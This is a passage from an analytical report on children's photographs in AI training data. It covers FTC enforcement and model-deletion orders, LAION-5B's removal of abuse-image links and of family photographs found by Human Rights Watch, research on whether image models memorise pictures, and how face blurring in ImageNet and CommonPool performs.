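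The limit on excessive collection does not help much, because it stops a company from demanding extra information as a condition of taking part, and the sticker company would train on pictures that the child had to upload anyway. The arrangement favours large companies that build their own models over small ones that would need to send the data elsewhere. A small company might try to avoid this problem by hiring a contractor to train its model. The rule does not treat a contractor as a third party if it only supports the service's internal operations and uses the data for nothing else, but whether training a model counts as such support is debatable.

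According to Data Protection Report, the FTC also did not say whether the consent requirement covers AI training on pictures collected before the amendments took effect, what a company must do when a parent withdraws consent after training has finished, or how the duty to delete applies to training data. The second question is the hardest in practice, because a company can delete a child's pictures in minutes but usually cannot remove their influence from a trained model without retraining it on the remaining pictures. Companies have had to remove that influence only when the FTC ordered them to delete the models.

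### Everalbum

The American company Everalbum launched a photo storage app called Ever in 2015. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped users' pictures by the faces in them, with face recognition switched on by default. According to the FTC's announcement of the case, the company then combined millions of faces taken from users' photographs with faces from public datasets to build four datasets for developing face recognition. It used the technology developed from one of them in the app and in software that its business arm, Paravision, sold to other companies without giving them users' pictures.

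The FTC brought the Everalbum case under Section 5, not COPPA. Its complaint rested on two broken promises, and it did not argue that training on family photographs was unlawful in itself. Everalbum stated on a help page published in July 2018 that face recognition was off unless users turned it on, but most users could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also told people who closed their accounts that it would delete their pictures, but it deleted none of them until at least October 2019.

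The company had given users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union a choice from May 2018. Rohit Chopra, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, argued that the three states' biometric laws had made the company more careful in those states. His statement appears in the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021).

The settlement, which the FTC proposed in January 2021 and later finalised, required Everalbum to delete:

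- the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- the face templates it had made without users' express consent;
- all models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' photographs.

For consumer apps, the company must also get users' express consent before it makes face templates from their pictures or uses those pictures to develop face recognition. The order runs for 20 years. Everalbum paid nothing, because the FTC generally cannot seek a fine for a first deception under Section 5. Chopra regretted this, but called the deletion of the models "an important course correction". The FTC's $170 million COPPA settlement with Google and YouTube in 2019 had, by his account, let the companies keep algorithms they had improved with illegally obtained data on children.

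A photo storage app holds many pictures of children, and the order covered models trained on them without anyone having to establish the ages of the people pictured. But the order requires consent for future training only from the account holder, so, as with the Flickr licences, an uncle could consent for the nieces and nephews in his albums.

The settlement had a modest practical effect. The Ever app had closed months earlier, in August 2020, according to the law firm Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), while Paravision stayed in business. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* reported that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms.

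### WW and Kurbo

A year later the FTC obtained the same remedy under COPPA in a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The Justice Department, which took the case to court for the FTC, said the companies had marketed the app to children as young as eight and unlawfully collected their health information. This included records of weight, food and activity, but not photographs. According to the lawyers Millar and Marshall, the companies also kept the information indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it.

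The court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022, and WW and Kurbo paid $1.5 million. They had 30 days to delete the information they had collected in breach of the rule, unless they then got parents' consent, and 90 days to destroy any "Affected Work Product" and confirm this to the FTC in a sworn statement. According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the term covers any model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with personal information from children who used Kurbo. The companies may keep information they collect in future for no more than a year after a child last uses the app. Another common name for an order to destroy models is "algorithmic disgorgement", as in the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

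Read literally, the words "in whole or in part" in these orders mean that a single unlawful picture is enough to require deleting a model trained on a billion lawful ones. A company can retrain a small face recognition model in days at modest cost, but losing a large image generator could cost it far more than any fine the FTC has collected from a children's service. A developer who keeps a record of which pictures went into which model can at least limit the loss by showing which models never used the unlawful data.

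Enforcing an order to delete a model depends heavily on the company's own account of what it deleted. The FTC can demand records and take testimony, and lying in a sworn statement is a crime. But a copy of the model looks the same as any other file, and customers may already have one.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

Everalbum and WW held both the data and any models made from them, but the FTC's 2026 case against the dating site OkCupid concerned photographs that had gone to another company. In September 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the AI company Clarifai, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for training data. "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this", Zeiler wrote, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

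OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* alleges that the site gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photographs, along with demographic and location data, without payment or a contract limiting their use. OkCupid had promised in its privacy policy to share users' data only with certain partners or after giving users a chance to opt out. After The New York Times reported on the pictures in 2019, OkCupid told users that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false.

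The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in March as a settlement, does not require anyone to delete anything. It bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, requires them to keep records and report changes for ten years, and lasts 20 years. It includes no payment, and the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

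Clarifai deleted the pictures anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April 2026, more than eleven years after it received them. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with anyone else. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long it had used them.

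Trahan welcomed the deletion and said that the FTC should never have settled for less. The FTC's spokesperson called the issue "completely baseless". The FTC lacked the power to fine either OkCupid or, earlier, Everalbum. It had not accused Clarifai of any wrongdoing, so it had no settlement with the company that held the models. Still, it could have asked for a term requiring OkCupid to request deletion from Clarifai, and the order contains no such term. Trahan's criticism seems fair on that point.

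The complaint does not mention children, and OkCupid is a site for adults, but the limits of deception law matter more for children's pictures on general photo services. A company commits deception under Section 5 only if it misleads people. If OkCupid's privacy policy had stated plainly that it gave users' photographs to AI developers, the FTC would have had no deception case. A photo service whose adult users upload pictures of their children can avoid a deception charge by making the same disclosure, and COPPA does not cover these pictures because they come from the parents.

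### How fines add up, and the TikTok settlement

COPPA does not specify how many violations a company commits when it collects several pictures from each of many children. If the sticker company collected pictures from 1,000 children without asking their parents, and the government counted one violation per child, the maximum penalty would be about $53.1 million, at the 2025 limit of $53,088 per violation. For a continuing failure, such as keeping pictures past their deletion date, each day counts as a separate violation, so the maximum for a full year would be about $19.4 million. Courts must consider the company's culpability, its record and its ability to pay, and most cases settle for much less. Penalties go to the government, not to the families.

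The table divides the amount companies agreed to pay in each of five COPPA cases by the 2025 maximum penalty per violation. The maximum was lower in earlier years, so the older payments represent somewhat more violations than the table shows.

| Case | Payment | Violations this would cover at the 2025 maximum | Order to delete models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical.ly, 2019 | $5.7 million | 107 | No |
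| Google and YouTube, 2019 | $170 million | 3,202 | No |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | $1.5 million | 28 | Yes |
| Amazon (Alexa), 2023 | $25 million | 471 | No |
| TikTok, 2026 | $300 million, plus $100 million on a condition | 5,651, or 7,535 with the condition met | None announced |

Each of these services had far more young users than the number in the third column. WW paid the smallest sum and was the only company in the table that had to destroy models.

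The TikTok case is the largest and is not fully resolved. TikTok's predecessor, the video app Musical.ly, settled with the FTC in 2019. It agreed to take down videos made by children under 13, destroy information it had collected improperly or get parents' consent for it, and keep records for government inspection. Some of those duties last until 2029, according to Rijo (2026, *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection*). The government sued TikTok and its Chinese parent company ByteDance in 2024, alleging that they were still collecting children's information without parental consent.

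On 21 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement of up to $400 million. TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million if the court ended the 2019 order. The additional payment is about seventeen times the original fine. The department argued that TikTok had since changed its ownership, management and privacy practices. Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, points out that the government would in effect receive more money if it persuaded the court to stop supervising the company.

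In a tentative ruling on 18 September, Judge George Wu in Los Angeles wrote that without more detail the court could not tell whether the changes amounted to "a durable remedy" (quoted in Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At a hearing three days later, he said that the department's request was not enough reason to end the order (Law360, *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that he had rejected the whole $400 million settlement, but the motion before the court concerned only the 2019 order. The tentative ruling left the government free to try again with better evidence. Unless the government succeeds, the 2019 duties continue and the last $100 million does not fall due.

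TikTok's settlement concerns the collection of children's data, not model training, and the Justice Department stressed that the claims were only allegations. No US regulator appears to have fined a company specifically for training a model on children's photographs. The closest case is Amazon's, which involved voice recordings. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely, and that they were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children, whose speech differs from adults'. Amazon disputed the claims but paid $25 million, and the settlement barred it from building or improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete.

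## Children's photographs in LAION-5B and their removal

In 2024 the German nonprofit LAION deleted several hundred links to photographs of children from LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets, after an advocacy organisation found them. This is the best-documented removal of children's photographs from a training dataset, and no regulator ordered it. LAION was already removing links to images of child sexual abuse, but the method it used for this does not identify ordinary family photographs.

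### How LAION built the dataset

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.85 billion image links with captions. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) say they built the dataset because OpenAI and other companies had kept their own datasets private, so outside researchers could not replicate the companies' work.

LAION-5B, like CommonPool, draws on Common Crawl's snapshots of the web. LAION downloaded the images that had alt text, a written description that software reads aloud to blind visitors. It then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to compare each picture with its description, and discarded every pair that scored below a set threshold. This reduced about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion.

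This filter favours pictures with informative descriptions. If a school describes a picture as "two boys painting a mural" to help a blind parent, the picture also has a good chance of ending up in the dataset. A picture labelled "IMG_0042" would probably fail the filter. The builders gave each entry separate scores for sexual content and watermarks, but did not record whether the picture showed a child.

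Schuhmann and colleagues advised people to use LAION-5B only for academic research. Developers nonetheless trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on parts of it.

### The withdrawal of December 2023

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Gizmodo reported 3,226 suspected images, and Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, reported more than 1,000 verified ones.

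LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. It told Fortune (2023) that it had "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content". It also urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months.

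Both Thiel and LAION relied on hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file and that can be used to identify it. Child protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images, so a dataset owner can compare its own hashes with theirs and delete the matches without opening the pictures. The Stanford researchers did not view the abuse images either, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

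A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if the file changes at all. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, computes a perceptual hash, which stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Thiel used both, and also searched for pictures that resembled those already found. LAION used cryptographic hashes, which it had computed for the whole dataset in early 2023 to stop anyone from swapping in false images.

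| Source of the hash list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, counting each link once | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

Thiel's short list produced the most matches, presumably because it came from pictures in LAION-5B itself. LAION removed all 2,236 links, and thinks more than half of them were already dead.

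LAION also calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to known abuse images in the dataset. This claim is too strong, because an exact hash misses a resized copy of a known image unless somebody has listed that copy too. The lists also omit abuse images that no organisation has catalogued, and Thiel's searches turned up many new candidates that outside organisations later verified.

### Why hash lists miss family photographs

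The six-year-old's birthday picture from the first section is not on any of these lists. The lists cover files collected by police and child protection organisations that are illegal wherever they appear, and the birthday picture is legal on her mother's page. The objection is to its use in a training dataset without permission, and software cannot tell from the picture whether permission was given.

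In principle, families could supply hashes of their own pictures. The American child protection organisation NCMEC runs a service like this, Take It Down, for nude or sexual pictures of people under 18. No such scheme exists for ordinary family photographs. It would need perceptual hashes, because websites usually resize and recompress what people upload. Families would have to hash every picture, including those that relatives and schools had posted, and dataset builders would have to agree to check the list.

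LAION's other filters do not catch ordinary photographs of children either. When LAION cleaned the dataset, it also deleted images that had both a high score for sexual content and suspicious words in the caption, but a photograph of a child with a birthday cake gets a low score. Finding such photographs therefore requires a person to look at the images, as a researcher did in 2024.

### What Human Rights Watch found

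Hye Jung Han, a researcher at the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch, began investigating after girls in several countries reported that classmates had used AI to make sexual images of them. Han wanted to know why the fakes of Brazilian children looked so realistic, and the search led to the training data.

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states in LAION-5B. They included pictures of births, children blowing out birthday candles, school presentations and teenagers at a carnival. One showed a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and the information stored with the picture gave both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital.

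A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* reported another 190 photographs, from every Australian state and territory. One showed two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural. The caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth, none of which seemed to appear anywhere else online. Schools and photographers hired by families had posted some of the pictures. Human Rights Watch treats anyone under 18 as a child.

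The web address alone sometimes contained a child's name, so even a bare list of links, without captions, can expose a child.

Human Rights Watch and LAION disagree about how public the pictures were. Human Rights Watch says it could not find many of them through a search engine, and some did not appear on the public versions of the sites they came from. LAION told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that everything in its dataset was publicly available. Both can be right, because a picture can be hard to find but open to anyone who has its address. One picture was a frame from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps a video out of search results but lets anyone with the address watch it. Common Crawl's software needs only the address. The person who chose that setting probably expected a small audience, which would weigh against a scraper in the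 GDPR's balancing test.

YouTube told Ars Technica that scraping of this kind breaks its terms of service (*AI trains on kids’ photos even when parents use strict privacy settings*, 2024). Common Crawl's director had already said that filtering the material was LAION's job (Roytburg, *AI models illegally training on real children*, 2024). LAION in turn pointed to the sites that hosted the pictures and to the parents.

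### Whether the sample shows how common such pictures are

Human Rights Watch says that it examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset and that its count is therefore probably far too low. Information Age puts the Australian sample at 5,850 links, or one in a million. If 190 of those links led to identifiable pictures of Australian children, and if the sample was representative, the whole dataset would contain about 190 million such pictures.

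That figure is not credible. Australia has fewer than six million people under 18, so it would mean more than 30 identifiable pictures of each of them. The United States has about twelve times Australia's population. If American children appeared at the same rate per child, they would account for about 40% of all the pictures in LAION-5B, a dataset full of products, places and logos.

Han told Ars Technica that the sample was random, while LAION told Information Age that it was "handpicked". Lavoipierre (2024), in *The world's biggest AI models were trained using images of Australian kids*, reported that the sample ranged from potatoes to planets, and that Han thought children were over-represented in the dataset. Human Rights Watch's reports do not explain how it chose the links. The arithmetic and the variety of the finds both suggest that the links were not drawn evenly from the whole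 dataset. The 190 pictures covered every state and territory and included children whom captions identified as members of six First Nations peoples. A search for Australian material would produce a result like that, and a draw from one part of the dataset might too.

The counts are therefore a minimum. Human Rights Watch is almost certainly right that the dataset includes many more children, since it is very unlikely that one researcher found them all. But LAION is right that nobody can derive a total from Human Rights Watch's sample.

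### The 399 links and the 720 children

Han's report is dated 30 May 2024 in LAION's log, and LAION promised on 1 June to remove the pictures. In early July it told Australian reporters that it had done so. At about the same time, Han told Ars Technica that the Brazilian links were still there. Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote in a submission to a United Nations committee that LAION had not confirmed the removal as of 16 August. LAION may have deleted the links from its working copy, but outsiders could not check because the dataset was offline throughout.

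On 30 August, LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset called Re-LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* confirmed that the new version no longer contained the pictures the organization had reported.

LAION and Human Rights Watch report different totals mostly because LAION counts links and Human Rights Watch counts children, although neither organisation says so. LAION reports 399 links, in batches of 41 and 358. Human Rights Watch reports 720 children, of whom 358 are Brazilian and 362 Australian. It had first announced 170 and 190 photographs, 360 in total, so there would be an average of two children per photograph, which is plausible for pictures of siblings and school classes. LAION's total could still exceed 360 if some photographs appeared at more than one address or if Han sent further links. The number 358 in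 both accounts refers to links for LAION and children for Human Rights Watch.

LAION also wrote that only some of the 399 links contained private information about children, and that it could not confirm this for many of the others. It removed all 399 links as a precaution. Human Rights Watch likewise says only that some of the photographs came with sensitive details. As a German organisation, LAION is subject to the GDPR, which counts a recognisable face as personal data. LAION's test for private information seems to have been narrower than that.

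### Re-LAION-5B and the old copies

Re-LAION-5B contains 5.53 billion links, all from LAION-5B. LAION published two versions. The first leaves out about 65 million entries that had both a very high score for sexual content and suspicious words in the caption. The second uses a lower cut-off score and leaves out about 176 million. People must state their affiliation and agree to conditions to download either version. LAION still advises against using the data in commercial products.

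Holders of the old dataset can also use the release to clean their copies, by comparing their list of links with the new one and deleting any missing from it. LAION did not publish the deleted links separately, because such a list would direct people to the abuse images. The comparison does not show which links led to abuse, or identify the 399 links to family photographs, because the new version also lacks tens of millions of harmless entries.

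This comes close to what the GDPR requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, and a controller that has made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the erasure request. But LAION can only urge people to clean their copies. If Han's research took place after December 2023, Han must have worked from a copy or an index that survived the withdrawal.

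### Removal on request

LAION's website has a form for requesting the removal of an entry, but a parent must first find the entry, which is difficult. In 2022 the company Spawning opened a site called Have I Been Trained?, where people could search LAION-5B by typing words or uploading a picture, and then object to an image's use in training. Stability AI said it would respect these objections when it trained the third version of its Stable Diffusion model.

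Most of the site's users were artists looking for their own work. Unlike artists, who know what they have published, parents may not know which pictures of their child a school or relative has posted. To search by image, they would also have to upload a picture of the child to another company. An objection does not affect existing models or developers who ignore it.

According to Roytburg, Han asked LAION to stop taking in children's data and to regularly search for and remove such data, which would have spared families this work. As of June 2024, LAION had agreed to neither. Re-LAION-5B adds no new links, so it adds no new photographs of children, but LAION has not announced regular searches for those already in the dataset.

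LAION says parents should take the pictures down. It told Information Age that they "should behave responsibly and not post private sensitive data" about their children. It argues that as long as a picture stays online, other organisations can collect it for datasets that outsiders will never see. Han called the advice "not just unrealistic, but frankly, outrageous" in Ars Technica, and argued that families should be able to share pictures without worrying about later misuse.

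LAION is right that deleting a picture at its source does more than deleting one link to it, but parents don't always control the page where the picture appears. In several of Human Rights Watch's examples, a school or a photographer controlled it.

Both sides agree that LAION's openness made the investigation possible. Human Rights Watch concedes that it could not have done the research otherwise, and that companies' private datasets "continue to go unexamined". LAION was criticized after publishing its data, while a company that trained on the same pictures and kept its list secret would have escaped criticism, which gives companies a reason not to publish. Human Rights Watch wants a law that forbids anyone from scraping children's data for AI. Brazil's regulator provisionally stopped Meta from training on its users' data in July 2024, weeks after the first report, as described in the section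 on Brazil.

### Whether trained models keep the pictures

Human Rights Watch says that AI models "cannot forget data they were trained on" and can reproduce identical copies of it. LAION disputes the second claim. In its evidence to an Australian Senate committee, Human Rights Watch (2024) cites two sources for the second claim. One is a news article about an artist who found private medical photographs in a training dataset, which does not address what a model can reproduce. The other is an experiment that Carlini and colleagues published in 2023.

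Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 pictures that occurred most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in all. They found 109 near copies of training pictures, many of them photographs of recognisable people. LAION is therefore wrong if it means such models never reproduce a training image. But most of the copied pictures had occurred at least 100 times in the training data. When the researchers tried 10,000 of the most unusual pictures, they recovered none from Stable Diffusion. They recovered 3 out of 500 from Imagen, a Google model, and each had occurred only once in its training data.

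Work from 2025 helps explain the pattern. Bonnaire, Urfin, Biroli and Mézard trained image generators on different numbers of celebrity portraits. The models needed about the same amount of training to produce convincing new faces, however many portraits they used. With further training, they eventually began to copy the portraits, but this took about ten times as long when there were ten times as many. A developer who trains on billions of pictures will normally stop long before the model begins to copy them, except for pictures that occur many times in the data.

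A birthday picture that appears once on a family blog is therefore at low risk of reproduction, while a picture of a child that a school uses as a banner on hundreds of pages, or that has gone viral, is at higher risk. In July 2024 Lavoipierre knew of no case in which a model had inadvertently reproduced a real child's picture, although a computer vision professor interviewed for the article thought it possible.

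The deepfakes that prompted the investigation do not depend on this kind of copying. Classmates in Brazil and Melbourne took the girls' pictures from social media and altered them with AI tools. Someone can also train a general model further on a handful of pictures of one child. Both methods work on children whose pictures were never in LAION-5B, so deleting links from the dataset does not protect children from them.

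Human Rights Watch's better argument is that the pictures improved the model's general ability to draw children. Han told Roytburg that they had "absolutely contributed" to realistic images of Brazilian children, including sexual ones. A model does need pictures of children to draw children well, but a few hundred among billions make no measurable difference, and removing them does not reduce the ability. Only leaving out pictures of children on a large scale might reduce it, which a later section covers.

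The claim that models cannot forget is close to true, because the reliable way to remove a picture is still to retrain the model without it. Researchers have tried to find and delete the particular numbers in a model that store a memorised image, but Kowalczuk and colleagues found in 2025 that slightly altered prompts brought the images back. They had more success with further training aimed at the prompts that triggered copies. The remaining option is to destroy the model, as in the American deletion orders, but no regulator has ordered this for a model trained on LAION-5B.

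Memorisation also affects whether the GDPR applies to the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting those data out of it is insignificant. A developer may be able to show this for a one-off family photograph in a very large training set, but would have to test the model first for the school banner.

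## Blurring faces in ImageNet and CommonPool

LAION deleted links to children's photographs after someone found them. Other dataset builders keep the photographs and blur every face that software detects, so nobody has to work out which pictures show children. The ImageNet team did this in 2021 and the CommonPool team did it in 2023.

### Children in ImageNet

ImageNet, introduced in 2009, is a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures from the web. Most work with it uses a subset of about 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories, which its builders chose for a yearly competition. Only three of those categories (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player) are kinds of people.

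People also appear in many of the other categories. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, audited the subset and listed 30 categories that contain infants or children, and said there may be more. Infants appear in many of the pictures in "bassinet", "cradle", "crib" and "bib", since parents seldom photograph an empty crib. The list also includes "diaper", "tricycle" and "swing", and less obvious categories such as "screwdriver" and "plastic bag".

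Prabhu and Birhane set no age limit and did not count the children. They also reported nudity involving minors in some clothing categories, a problem that blurring faces cannot fix. They cited Article 8 of the GDPR, which does not apply because ImageNet does not offer a service to children. They also cited Article 14, which fits better. It requires a controller that did not obtain personal data directly from the person concerned to inform that person. If this would take disproportionate effort, the controller must at least publish the information.

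Their proposed remedies included replacing some pictures with new ones of people who had consented and been paid, and blurring faces with a technique that gives a measurable guarantee of privacy. ImageNet's team chose ordinary blurring, which has no such guarantee.

### What blurring cost ImageNet

*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team that included two of ImageNet's creators, Li Fei-Fei and Jia Deng, blurred the faces. They first ran Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face detector, over all 1,431,093 pictures in the subset. Paid workers then corrected the rectangles the software had drawn around faces and added the ones it had missed. The final count was 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of the subset.

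Prabhu and Birhane's software had found people's faces in only 83,436 pictures, partly because they did not examine the competition's test pictures. The workers' corrections also account for some of the difference. Yang and colleagues checked 500 pictures from ten categories crowded with people and found that Rekognition had missed 43 faces. After the workers' corrections, 19 were still missing.

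The team then trained 15 types of image recognition model on the original pictures, and again on pictures with blurred faces. With blurring, the share of test pictures labelled correctly on the first guess fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points, from about 70%. The share with the correct label among the first five guesses fell by an average of 0.4 points, from about 89%.

The loss was much larger for objects that people wear on their faces or hold against them. The five-guess score fell by 8.9 points for "harmonica" and by 8.7 for "mask". Yang and colleagues did not single out the categories with many children, but cribs and tricycles hardly overlap with faces, so blurring probably lowers the score only slightly for such categories.

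They also tried covering each face with a plain grey rectangle, which removes everything inside it, whereas a blur leaves some information behind. This lowered first-guess accuracy by 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 for blurring, so the safer method is only slightly worse for recognising objects.

The team examined only the competition subset, which is about a tenth of ImageNet. Blurring the official version also did not change the unblurred copies that laboratories had downloaded over the previous decade.

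### How CommonPool's script blurs faces

Paid workers could check 1.4 million pictures. At ten seconds a picture, checking CommonPool's 12.8 billion would take nearly 18,000 people a full year, so its builders relied on software alone. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, describe the process:

1. To save computing time, the software shrinks each picture to fit a square of 224 by 224 pixels.
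2. A free face detector called SCRFD draws a box around anything that looks like a face and gives the box a score.
3. The builders keep boxes that score above 0.3 and store their coordinates with the picture's address and caption.
4. When someone downloads the pictures, the script blurs the area inside the boxes.

The first step makes small faces harder to find. The script saves pictures up to 512 pixels wide, more than twice the width the detector worked with. In the six-year-old's birthday picture, the detector could easily miss the face of a cousin at the far end of the table if it were only 15 pixels wide in the detector's version. The same face would be about 34 pixels wide in the downloaded copy.

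Blurring is the default, but Hong and colleagues point out that a user can turn it off with a setting in the script. The original pictures stay on the sites that host them, so only the copies of users who keep the default are blurred.

The boxes can also be used against the people they are meant to protect. A user who turns blurring off can crop out every box and get a collection of faces without running a detector. In the 2025 audit described below, SCRFD marked faces in about a quarter of a random sample. At that rate, the whole dataset has boxes on about 3 billion pictures, although some surround cartoons or objects. A box records only where a face is, so it is not a face template, but finding faces is the first step in making templates.

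The builders could have left the boxes out and had the script detect faces during each download. Every user would then have had to run the detection, and a user who wanted faces could still have used a free detector. Publishing the boxes saved a good deal of computing, as much for users who wanted faces as for honest users.

### What a recall of 90 percent leaves visible

Gadre and colleagues tested SCRFD on 3,293 random pictures from CommonPool, counting a picture as a success only if the detector found every clearly visible face in it. Precision was 75.87%, so about three-quarters of the pictures the detector marked contained faces. Recall was 90.53%, so it succeeded on about nine in ten of the pictures that contained faces. Recall is the number that matters for privacy, because low precision only means that the script blurs some things other than human faces, such as dogs and dolls.

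The number of pictures behind each percentage can be worked out, and scaled up to the whole dataset.

| Result | Test pictures | All of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with visible faces | 528 | 2.05 billion |
| Detector found every visible face | 478 | 1.86 billion |
| Detector missed at least one visible face | 50 | 194 million |
| Detector marked a face where there was none | 152 | 591 million |

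The sample had only 50 misses, so the true figure for the third row could be roughly 140 to 250 million. Rekognition did better on the same pictures, with a recall of 93.75%, but would still leave about 128 million pictures with a visible face. Even a recall of 99.9%, which neither program came near, would leave 2 million.

Hong and colleagues checked the blurring independently in 2025. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 random pictures from CommonPool and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and SCRFD had marked none. They inspected these pictures and confirmed real human faces in 854, while the rest were drawings or false alarms. From this they estimated that 100 to 119 million pictures in the full dataset show real faces but have no face boxes.

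Their estimate is lower than the 194 million in the table mainly because they left out pictures in which SCRFD had found some faces and missed others, such as a class photograph with two pupils unblurred. They also could not count faces that both programs had missed. Their estimate is therefore a minimum, and the two results are consistent.

Of the 854 pictures, 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At that rate, about 6 million pictures in CommonPool show a young child's face that the script does not blur. Again, this is a minimum because it excludes teenagers and any child whose age was in doubt.

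The faces that SCRFD missed were smaller and darker on average than those it found, and Rekognition estimated that they were younger, though Hong and colleagues warn that its age estimates are unreliable. If the missed faces do tend to be younger, blurring protects children less well than adults. Gadre and colleagues had tested SCRFD for such differences on FairFace, a collection of face pictures sorted by age, sex and race, and it found the main face in every picture. But the faces in FairFace are large and central, so the test could not have revealed a problem with small faces in the background.

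Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. A stranger could not recognise many of them, but Hong and colleagues also found some that were clear and high-quality.

### Names, documents and places

The builders of CommonPool did not remove names from captions, so a caption can still identify a child whose face is blurred. One picture in the audit showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and medical condition. Hong and colleagues found it by searching captions for words such as "child". They also found a child's passport and children's birth certificates, which remain readable after face blurring. They traced many of these pictures to news articles and blogs, and thought that parents might have agreed to publication there.

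The download script also reads the data that cameras store in picture files. In the 12.8 million entries that Hong and colleagues examined, about 102,000 pictures had location tags. They rechecked 5,000 of these and found that 28.6% gave precise coordinates. If these proportions hold across CommonPool, about 29 million pictures include precise coordinates, which give the family's address when the picture was taken at home.

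Few of the pictures from children's websites showed children. Hong and colleagues checked 315 entries from sites that belong to approved COPPA compliance schemes, and 14 showed a child's face. A much larger group of pictures, from sites rated safe for children, consisted mostly of toys and cartoons. These results suggest that a dataset builder who excluded every children's website would lose many pictures of toys but keep most of the pictures of children, which are on blogs, news sites and photo hosts.

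### Whether blurring takes a picture outside the law

If a blurred photograph is no longer personal data, a dataset builder needs neither consent nor any other legal ground to use it. American and European rules differ on how much blurring is needed before a photograph stops being personal data.

The American position is more permissive. Under FTC guidance on COPPA, a children's website does not have to notify parents or obtain their consent before posting children's photographs if it first blurs their facial features and removes other personal information, such as location data. The guidance does not address the child's clothes, body or surroundings.

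In the sticker app from the section on COPPA, a child uploads a picture and the company blurs the face before showing the picture to other users. The guidance covers this, but it probably does not cover a company that blurs the public copy and keeps the original to train a model. The COPPA Rule excuses an operator that removes personal information from a child's post only if the operator also deletes it from its own records. A safer design would blur the face on the child's phone, because the FTC does not treat a picture as collected if it never leaves the device.

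When the FTC amended the rule in 2025, companies cited the blurring guidance and argued that an avatar, a cartoon figure made from a child's picture, hides the child's identity just as a blur does. State attorneys general replied that someone might reconstruct the face from the avatar. The FTC did not add avatars to its definition of personal information because it lacked evidence that they identify anyone. But an avatar that an operator collects from a child and combines with another identifier is personal information, and by the same logic so is a blurred picture stored with the child's name. The FTC also added gait patterns to the definition, so a video of a child walking may identify the child even when the face is blurred.

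Neither the guidance nor the amended rule helps the builders of CommonPool much. COPPA probably does not apply to them, and if it did, they would not meet the guidance's conditions because their script leaves captions and location data in place.

Under the GDPR, a child can be identifiable from a school uniform, a wheelchair, a street sign or a caption as well as from their face. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people and software can sometimes recognise a person from height and clothing. They say the main danger of their method is that it could give a false impression of guaranteed privacy.

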